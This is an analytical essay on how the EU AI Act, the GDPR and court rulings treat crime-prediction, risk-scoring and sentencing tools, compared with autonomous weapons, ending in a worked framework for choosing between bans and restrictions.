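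The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the reason that a conviction, or detention on suspicion, links the person to a crime. This is less convincing than the fingerprint case. Fingerprints are evidence about the burglary detectives are trying to solve, whereas a conviction shows what somebody did and the score predicts what they will do next. Two burglars with identical records can get different scores because only one has a job. That difference comes entirely from their profiles, which is what the ban was supposed to prevent.

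Another of the Commission's examples is even harder to defend. Police calculate a reoffending score for young suspects soon after detaining them, and the draft treats this as high-risk rather than prohibited because the detention supplies the facts. But the score assumes that the suspect committed the first offence, which no court has yet decided.

### How lawmakers drew the line

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, listed both reoffending scores and predictions based on profiles as high-risk, and did not ban any kind of crime prediction.

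In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban nearly all tools that predict offending. The ban covered first offences and reoffending, whether criminal or administrative, and predictions based on a person's location or past criminal behaviour. Its text did not contain the word "solely". Campaign groups had asked for such a ban, arguing that these tools repeat the biases in police records. The member governments, which share lawmaking power with Parliament, had preferred to keep the tools on the high-risk list.

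The two sides reached a compromise in December 2023. Parliament got a ban, but the final wording added "solely" and the exception for human assessments, and it left reoffending tools on the high-risk list.

Parliament's version would have deprived police and courts of some tools they value. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission cites OxRec, which the Dutch probation service uses to estimate the risk of violent reoffending, as an example of how such systems can help authorities with few resources. EU law also requires an assessment of the danger of reoffending for people accused or convicted of sexual offences against children. Under Parliament's ban, officials would have had to make that assessment without AI profiling, and it isn't clear that they would have made it better.

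Critics who find the final ban too narrow point to the word "solely". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the ban limited in scope for this reason. A company can often sell a tool for use on suspects and prisoners even if using it to score the general public would be illegal.

Statewatch, a civil liberties group, objects more broadly to how the Act treats security agencies. Statewatch's *Cop out* says the EU agency that runs migration and policing databases is building software to profile travellers, and calls some of the other uses under study "incredibly invasive". The Act classes tools that assess the risk posed by people entering the EU as high-risk rather than prohibited, so border authorities may use them on travellers nobody suspects of anything.

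Other complaints concern clarity. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the bans require a case-by-case assessment and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "solely" means. Until it does, police forces have to guess how much evidence they need beyond a profile for an assessment to count as supported.

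The Act's treatment of tools that use only criminal records is especially unclear. Article 5 does not mention past criminal behaviour, but the high-risk list does. The Commission's draft first says that the entry on that list excludes tools based solely on past criminal behaviour, then says that the parts of the entry are alternatives, which suggests that it includes them. Treating such tools as high-risk seems most sensible, since a conviction is at least a verifiable fact. The Commission could remove the doubt in its final text, but it set no formal timetable for adopting one, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

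Deleting "solely" would have made the ban wider and easier to apply, which would have answered much of both complaints. Lawmakers accepted some vagueness to keep tools like OxRec.

### What applies now

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to penalise breaches since that August, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The duties for high-risk police and court tools were due to follow on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)) and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027.

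Missing technical standards were one of the reasons. These standards would set out in detail how makers can comply, and a maker that follows them is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

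A police force that scores ordinary residents is already breaking the law, but because of the delay, one that scores detained suspects does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties on data, records and oversight. The Commission presents those duties as the safeguards for tools that fall within the exception. For now, defendants have to rely on data protection law, criminal procedure and any safeguards their own country has added.

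Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act gives a grace period to systems already on the market when the duties begin. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring such systems into compliance, so an agency that wants to avoid the paperwork has a reason to buy early.

### Fines and enforcement

| Breach | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|
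| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| High-risk duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

In both rows, the percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million for selling a banned tool and up to €30 million for neglecting its duties on a permitted one. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that these are maximums and that the actual fine depends on the case. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

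The fines may deter software companies more than police forces. A police force has no turnover, and each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. In some countries, a police force that uses a banned tool may therefore face an order to stop but no fine.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers apply to the makers of models such as those behind chatbots, while national authorities are mainly responsible for stopping a police force from profiling residents.

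No fine or order under the crime-prediction ban seems to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that police forces are complying, because a force that used a banned tool would have little reason to disclose it, and the people it scored might never find out.

### When a score counts as the decision

EU data protection law restricted automated decisions long before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even these require safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human reconsider the decision.

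An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and, in general terms, how it worked, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret, much as the maker of COMPAS did. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision.

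The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

A separate 2016 directive, not the GDPR, governs police and criminal courts when they deal with crime. Its similar rule allows a solely automated decision with serious effects only if a law authorises it and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The court does not appear to have applied the SCHUFA reasoning to a sentencing score. If it did, the result would depend on how judges use the score in practice. Virginia's judges follow only about half of their tool's recommendations, which looks much less like "drawing strongly"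 on a score than the bank's refusals did. A court whose judges nearly always followed the score would be more likely to fall under the rule, even if a judge signed every sentence.

The SCHUFA test covers cases that the AI Act's ban does not, because it depends on how much the recipient relies on a prediction, while the ban depends mainly on what the prediction is based on. The SCHUFA test is also harder to apply, since showing that human review is nominal requires evidence from many decisions.

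The court had already described proper review in *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case about airline passengers. Governments run passenger data through software to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court required a person to check each match individually against objective criteria. It also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons has a similar basis, since nobody can properly check a result against criteria that the machine may have changed.

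### Why the Act does not reach weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so neither its prohibited nor its high-risk list covers an army's autonomous drones or a targeting system like Lavender. The preamble explains that national security is the responsibility of the member states, and that international law is the better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. But there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, so the EU has left the matter to negotiations that any one country can block.

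The Act's military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not its buyer or technology. If a police force starts using a military surveillance system to look for suspects, the Act applies to that use. A product with both military and civilian buyers, such as image-recognition software sold to armies and police forces, has to comply when it is sold for civilian use.

Two agencies can use the same tool under different rules. A police force that used the terrorism predictor from the Commission's examples would break the law, but an intelligence service that used it exclusively for national security would fall outside the Act.

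The Act also does not specifically prohibit police use of autonomous weapons. It would apply to a police drone that chose and shot people by itself, but neither its prohibited list nor its high-risk list mentions weapons. The drone might still be illegal if it recognised faces in a public place, and human rights law would forbid most of its possible uses.

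## How a regulator should choose between a ban and a restriction

Autonomous weapons and sentencing tools are not quite comparable, because an autonomous weapon decides what to attack, while most sentencing tools only advise a judge. A fair comparison would be between uses in which the machine does the same job.

| | A machine advises and a person decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| War | Lavender's list of names, Maven's suggested targets | The Harpy, or a drone that searches for soldiers |
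| Criminal court | COMPAS scores, Virginia's risk score, Malaysia's recommended sentences | Software that imposes a sentence without a judge |

Courts limit machine decisions more strictly than armies do. Armies already use machines that select targets, whereas a judge still has to pass sentence in Wisconsin, Virginia and Malaysia. The Australian appeal judge Stern (2024), in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, observes a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. Governments mostly allow machines to advise in both fields. Lawmakers can therefore consistently oppose weapons that decide whom to kill while accepting risk scores that only advise a judge.

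A target list and a risk score both rate a person using data about other people. But a defendant's lawyer can dispute the score at a hearing, while someone on a target list doesn't know the list exists. The list needs stricter rules on human approval, yet it is the courts that have them, and none of the three proposed weapons bans covers Lavender.

A system meant to advise can also end up deciding in practice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan for software to read the hearing transcript and evidence in unemployment benefit appeals and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review and sign. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy, so agreeing would be easier. Regulators should classify such a system by how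 much time and evidence reviewers have and how often they reject its advice, as the EU's top court did when it asked whether a bank "draws strongly" on a credit score.

### Whether dignity requires a human judge

If it is degrading for a machine to decide whom to kill, it may also be degrading for a machine to decide whom to imprison, depending on the reason. An objection to machines deciding who dies covers only death sentences, but an objection to sorting people by data before doing them serious harm also covers prison terms and perhaps deportation.

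In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2024) gives a separate argument for keeping human judges, which is that people have reason to care how a court reaches its decision as well as how persuasive its written judgment is. He is replying to the law professor Eugene Volokh, who would let a machine replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its written judgments at least as persuasive as those of human judges.

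Defendants need an explanation that they can understand and that legally justifies the sentence. It must also give the real reason for the sentence, and an AI system that writes fluently could fail to do this without anyone noticing. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was relying on snow in the pictures. A sentencing system could similarly rely on a defendant's postcode, then produce a convincing paragraph about how serious the offence was.

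Tasioulas also argues that a judge can take responsibility for a particular sentence in a way that software can't. The officials who bought the software answer for that choice only in a general way, to everyone it affects. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami found that offenders preferred a human judge even when they knew a human might make more errors. Dhami favours the algorithm, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders have a point. Finally, a trial lets the defendant argue about the law with someone who is bound by the same law and has to respond.

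These arguments fit sentencing better than war. Enemy soldiers don't get a hearing before they are attacked, so an autonomous weapon doesn't deprive them of one. A criminal sentence also condemns the offender, whereas soldiers may lawfully kill enemies who have done nothing wrong. Supporters of a weapons ban therefore need other arguments, such as the finality of death or Heyns's view that a human should bear the burden of each killing. Someone could consistently oppose machine sentencing and accept machine targeting, or the reverse.

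Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects a general right to have a human decide. Machines often make fewer mistakes than people at the predictions they are suited to. A rushed hearing before a hostile official may be more humiliating than an impersonal calculation, and governments often act without giving reasons anyway. Huq also cites the US federal sentencing guidelines, which are in effect a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory instead of binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps widened too.

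In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi object to arguments that start from how badly humans make decisions. They say these arguments leave out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

Even Huq's position doesn't support fully automated sentencing. Huq would confine machines to predictions for which there is plenty of past data, and considers them unsuited to decisions with an ethical element. That may allow them to forecast reoffending, but not to decide how much punishment a burglary deserves. Huq saw no prospect of this changing in the foreseeable future. That is less certain now that language models can write moral and legal arguments, but Tasioulas's objection still applies, because a persuasive written judgment may not reveal how the machine reached the sentence.

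Regulators therefore have a good case for banning software that sends people to prison without a judge. The case depends on blame and personal responsibility, so it doesn't apply to every automated decision. A parking fine, for example, requires much less of either. Regulators could still allow advisory scores, provided that the judge really makes the decision.

### Whether a right of appeal would be enough

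Another view is that the chance to challenge a decision matters more than whether a human or an AI made it. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to general oversight of the systems. Huq retells a case that shows the appeal of this idea. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one official took the trouble to investigate.

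Huq answers that reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Human reviewers correct 60 of those errors, but they also overturn 10% of the 900 correct decisions, so errors rise from 100 to 130. With these invented figures, review reduces errors only if reviewers overturn fewer than one in 15 correct decisions. Huq adds that people with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not they are right. He would rather audit the whole system and give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

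The total number of errors is a poor measure for sentencing, though. Suppose all 100 errors made sentences too long, and appeals could only shorten them. Review would then spare 60 people excessive punishment but make 90 sentences too lenient. Criminal courts already accept similar trade-offs by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Appeals and audits also reveal different problems. A defendant can use an appeal to raise a fact that the database lacks, while an audit can reveal a racial bias that no defendant could see from a single case. A legislature should therefore provide both.

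Europe's experience suggests that a right to a human decision achieves little by itself. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity, and calls for other legal mechanisms that give people more agency.

For loans and benefits, a quick and serious appeal probably matters more than having a human make the original decision. But an appeal can't help someone a weapon has killed, so weapons regulators have to rely on rules that apply before the attack.

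### Seven questions to ask in order

The regulator can work through the following questions. Only the first can settle the choice by itself, and the regulator has to weigh the evidence from the others together.

| Question | Favours a ban | Favours a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the act wrong in itself, or do people only do it badly at present? | It is wrong in itself | Better methods could make it acceptable |
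| Can an outsider tell permitted uses from forbidden ones? | Only by forbidding the whole class | Yes |
| Can anyone reverse the errors? | No, or not in time | Yes |
| Is there a court or auditor to apply conditions? | No | Yes |
| What benefits would a ban forgo? | Few | Many |
| Will others comply? | Yes, or the ban helps without them | No, and holding back alone is dangerous |
| Can the regulator revise the rule later? | The ban can end if the evidence changes | The conditions can tighten if they fail |

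#### Wrong in itself, or badly done

If an act is wrong in itself, as the dignity argument holds for weapons that target people, safeguards and better machines do not remove the wrong. If stronger reasons could still outweigh it, as Purves and his co-authors think, the regulator should continue through the list and count the wrong as one of the harms.

#### Telling uses apart

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) measures how precisely a rule separates good uses from bad by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares how strongly the rule affects misuse with how strongly it affects legitimate use. A product above 1 means the harm the rule prevents is greater than the value it destroys.

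Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misuse of a technology does 300 units of harm and legitimate use is worth 100, so the value ratio is 3.

| Rule | Harm prevented | Value lost | Net gain | Product of the two ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban that everyone obeys | 300 | 100 | 200 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Conditions that stop 80% of misuse and 10% of legitimate use | 240 | 10 | 230 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
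| Conditions that stop 20% of misuse and 10% of legitimate use | 60 | 10 | 50 | 3 × 2 = 6 |

All three rules pass the test, but the weak conditions score twice as high as the ban and achieve a quarter as much. The regulator can therefore use the product to tell whether a rule is worth having, but has to compare the net gains to tell which rule is best.

Whether a restriction is better than a ban depends on how strong its conditions are. They are likely to be weak if inspectors can't tell whether anyone is obeying them. A ban on the whole class of systems then looks better, but only if inspectors can tell which systems belong to that class, which is hard with autonomous drones.

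Anderljung and Hazell think restricting access to a capability makes sense when later measures don't work well enough, the harm from misuse is large, and the restriction does little damage to legitimate use. They illustrate the first condition with nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep from spreading because a nuclear attack is hard to defend against and retaliation is dangerous. Cheap drones that hunt people raise a similar problem once an armed group has them. But the framework covers only intentional harm, so a regulator also has to consider accidents and honest errors, which account for most of what goes wrong in sentencing.

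#### Reversing errors

An appeal court can release a prisoner but can't give back the months already served, so the speed of an appeal matters as much as the right to one. A short sentence may be over before the court hears the case, and Ewert's challenge to the Canadian prison tests took 18 years. If corrections usually come after the harm is complete, the regulator should treat the errors as irreversible.

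Software also repeats its errors. A judge's mistaken belief affects one courtroom, but an error in a tool that a whole state uses affects every courtroom until someone notices it.

#### Who applies the conditions

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which specify in advance what people must do, and standards, which leave a court to work out the details after people have acted. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive reasonably is a standard. A ban or a restriction can take either form.

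| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No anti-personnel mines | No weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently foresee |
| Restriction | At most 10% of scattered mines still live after 30 days | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work for people to interpret and for courts to apply. The more often people will use a law, the stronger the case for a rule. Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour to apply each time, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 4 to apply. After 30 uses, the rule takes less time overall. Virginia's officials score thousands of offenders a year, so it is worth the legislature's time to specify exactly what a score may contain and what judges may do with it.

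Rules forbid some harmless acts and allow some harmful ones. The mine ban covers even a mine in an empty, well-guarded field, while the ban on cluster munitions does not cover harmful weapons that fall just outside its definition.

Somebody has to decide what a standard requires in particular cases. Judges can do this for sentencing when they hear appeals, but few commanders ever have to justify a particular strike in court. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) also notes that it is difficult to apply civilian oversight to the military.

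In 2010, automated trading caused a trillion-dollar stock market crash that lasted about 36 minutes. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) argues that a similar chain reaction between armies could be worse because no authority over both sides can enforce a failsafe.

For weapons, regulators should prefer rules to standards whether they choose a ban or a restriction. A limit of one hour over a mapped area of desert is a clear instruction, whereas a commander told to use appropriate judgment has to decide what that means, and perhaps nobody will ever check the decision.

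#### What a ban gives up

The loss from banning a tool is the benefit it provides beyond the best legal substitute. Little would be lost by banning secret risk formulas, because simple public ones predict about as well. A navy would lose much more from a ban on automatic missile defence, because no sailor can react in time.

People may also undervalue a machine because they dislike the idea of it. Huq reports that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The human method that replaced it found far fewer defective pipes.

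#### Whether others comply

A legislature can bind all of its own courts, and a state that bans risk scores doesn't become less safe because a neighbouring state keeps them. But governments that give up a weapon have to think about rivals who don't. Many countries gave up mines, but the largest military powers never joined the treaty, and five countries near Russia have left it. A ban that only some countries join can still be useful if it would close some of the markets where armed groups might buy the weapon, as a ban on cheap drones that hunt people would.

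#### Changing the rule later

A regulator that may be wrong should choose a rule it can correct. Under the CCW's consensus rule, one government could block the repeal of an outdated ban as easily as it can block a new one. The AI Act's high-risk list is easier to change than its bans. The American directive is the easiest to change because a single Pentagon official can rewrite it, but this also makes it easy to weaken.

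Permission can be hard to undo as well. Crootof (2019) warns in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that the law may get stuck with a technology it has adopted. Courts that have reorganised their work around a tool and trained staff to use it have a reason to keep it even if it performs badly.

### A simple test for cases that turn on consequences

If the act isn't wrong in itself, the choice depends on the likely effects of each rule. Let B be the benefit lost by choosing a ban over a restriction, and H the size of a serious harm. The probability of that harm is p_r under the restriction and p_b under the ban, and enforcement costs M_r and M_b respectively. B, H, M_r and M_b are all in the same units.

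The restriction has an expected cost of p_r × H + M_r. The ban costs p_b × H + M_b, plus the lost benefit B. The ban is therefore better if

B < (p_r − p_b)H + (M_r − M_b)

A ban is worth having if the extra harm and enforcement cost of the restriction exceed the benefit the ban gives up. B is 20 throughout the table, and all the numbers are invented.

| Case | H | p_r | p_b | (p_r − p_b)H | M_r − M_b | Better rule |
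|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large harm | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 30 | 0 | Ban |
| Smaller harm | 200 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 6 | 0 | Restriction |
| Large harm, leaky ban | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 10 | 0 | Restriction |
| Smaller harm, costly inspections | 200 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 6 | 15 | Ban |

The third case differs from the first only in that more people break the ban, so it no longer prevents enough harm to justify the lost benefit. If the harm is 1,000, the ban is better only when p_b is below 0.03. People who argue for a ban by describing how bad the harm would be also need to show that a ban would make the harm less likely than good conditions would.

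The last case shows why enforcement costs matter. A ban may be better even for a moderate harm if inspecting every use of a tool costs much more than checking that nobody owns it.

The test leaves out who benefits and who is harmed, although Simpson and Müller's policies show that a rule can save lives overall and still wrong the people whose risk it raises. It treats harm as one event of a known size, whereas real systems cause many small harms and occasionally a large one. It also leaves out how a ban in one country affects others and whether having no rule would be better than a ban or a restriction.

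The worst problem is that nobody knows the probabilities. If someone claims that H is a million, a difference of 0.00003 between p_r and p_b is enough to justify the ban in the example, and no study could detect a difference that small. A regulator should ask for evidence about the difference and repeat the calculation with several plausible values. If the answer changes across those values, the regulator can't settle the question from the calculation alone, but does know which number to investigate.

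### Moratoria and two-tier rules

A moratorium is a ban that is meant to end. It suits a practice that people do badly now but might learn to do well. In September 2021 the UN's human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards exist. Stop Killer Robots cites her call as part of a wider concern about civilian AI that it says should extend to weapons.

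A moratorium is only a temporary ban unless people use it to learn which rule is better. Suppose B is 20, H is 1,000, p_b is 0.02 and enforcement costs are equal, but the regulator doesn't know whether p_r is 0.05 or 0.03 and considers them equally likely. A ban is better by 10 if p_r is 0.05 and worse by 10 if it is 0.03, so the two rules are equally good on average. A trial that revealed the true figure would be worth 5 on average, because the regulator could then choose the better rule in either case.

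Testing during a moratorium is easier for courts than for armies. Researchers can calculate risk scores without showing them to judges, then check after a few years who reoffended. An army can test a drone on a range, but it can't fully reproduce an enemy who is trying to fool the drone, or a street full of frightened civilians.

A moratorium also needs a clear condition for ending. "Adequate safeguards" doesn't specify who decides what is adequate. A better condition would name the test, the acceptable error rate and the body that judges the results. The law should also specify whether the ban lapses or continues if that body never reports, since companies that want to sell the tool would have a reason to delay the report if the ban lapses by default, and opponents of the tool would have one if it continues.

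Two-tier rules, such as the ICRC's proposal and the AI Act, divide a field by use instead of by time. They let a regulator prohibit the worst uses without giving up the others, and they can attract governments that would reject a complete ban.

The weak point of combining a ban with restrictions is the boundary between them, because developers have an incentive to design products that fall just outside the ban. The boundary should therefore depend on something an outsider can check, such as whether a target profile represents people. The restrictions also have to be demanding enough that products just outside the ban are still controlled. The AI Act doesn't meet this condition yet, because its high-risk duties for police and court tools are not in force.

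### Objections to the procedure

The strongest objection is that a regulator shouldn't ask questions in sequence at all. In *On the Design of Legal Rules*, Kaplow (2019) examines legal procedures that first require proof of harm, then proof of benefit, and weigh the two only if both sides have met their burden. Kaplow finds that these procedures lead to worse decisions than weighing everything together. Suppose a court won't consider a harm below 10. It would then allow a practice with a harm of 8 and a benefit of 1, even though the harm far exceeds the benefit.

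This is a good reason not to treat the middle questions as hurdles. A weapon shouldn't escape a ban merely because some of its errors are reversible. The sequence is still useful for gathering evidence, since there is no point commissioning a study of benefits if the legislature has already decided that the act is wrong whatever the benefits. But Kaplow's criticism also applies to the question about wrongness if the answer is uncertain. A regulator who is only fairly confident that machine killing is wrong in itself should weigh that possibility in the final balance instead of treating it as either decisive or irrelevant.

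The procedure also starts with a question people will disagree about, which is what is wrong in itself. Campaigners could claim that any practice they dislike violates dignity. Shany (2023) discusses proposed new human rights, including the right to a human decision, and suggests examining the moral claims behind them, the analysis of the problem and the breadth of political support. A similar check would help here, though broad support doesn't prove a moral claim, and many sound claims began without it.

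The regulator may have a stake in the system it regulates. The Pentagon writes the rules for its own weapons, and Virginia's Sentencing Commission evaluates the tool it builds. An agency that wants to use a system will tend to overestimate B and underestimate p_r. Independent researchers should therefore produce at least one set of estimates, and the agency should publish the figures it relied on. Armies will refuse to publish some of these figures, which is another reason to give less weight to conditions that only the army can check.

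Finally, the procedure considers one tool at a time, but some harms build up across many tools. Tasioulas worries that if machines take over more legal decisions, fewer people will have the practice needed to judge cases well or to spot a machine's mistakes. Each tool might pass every question and still contribute to this loss of skill. A legislature could guard against it by having judges sentence a random share of cases without seeing any score. This would keep up the judges' skills and give researchers a comparison group for the tool.
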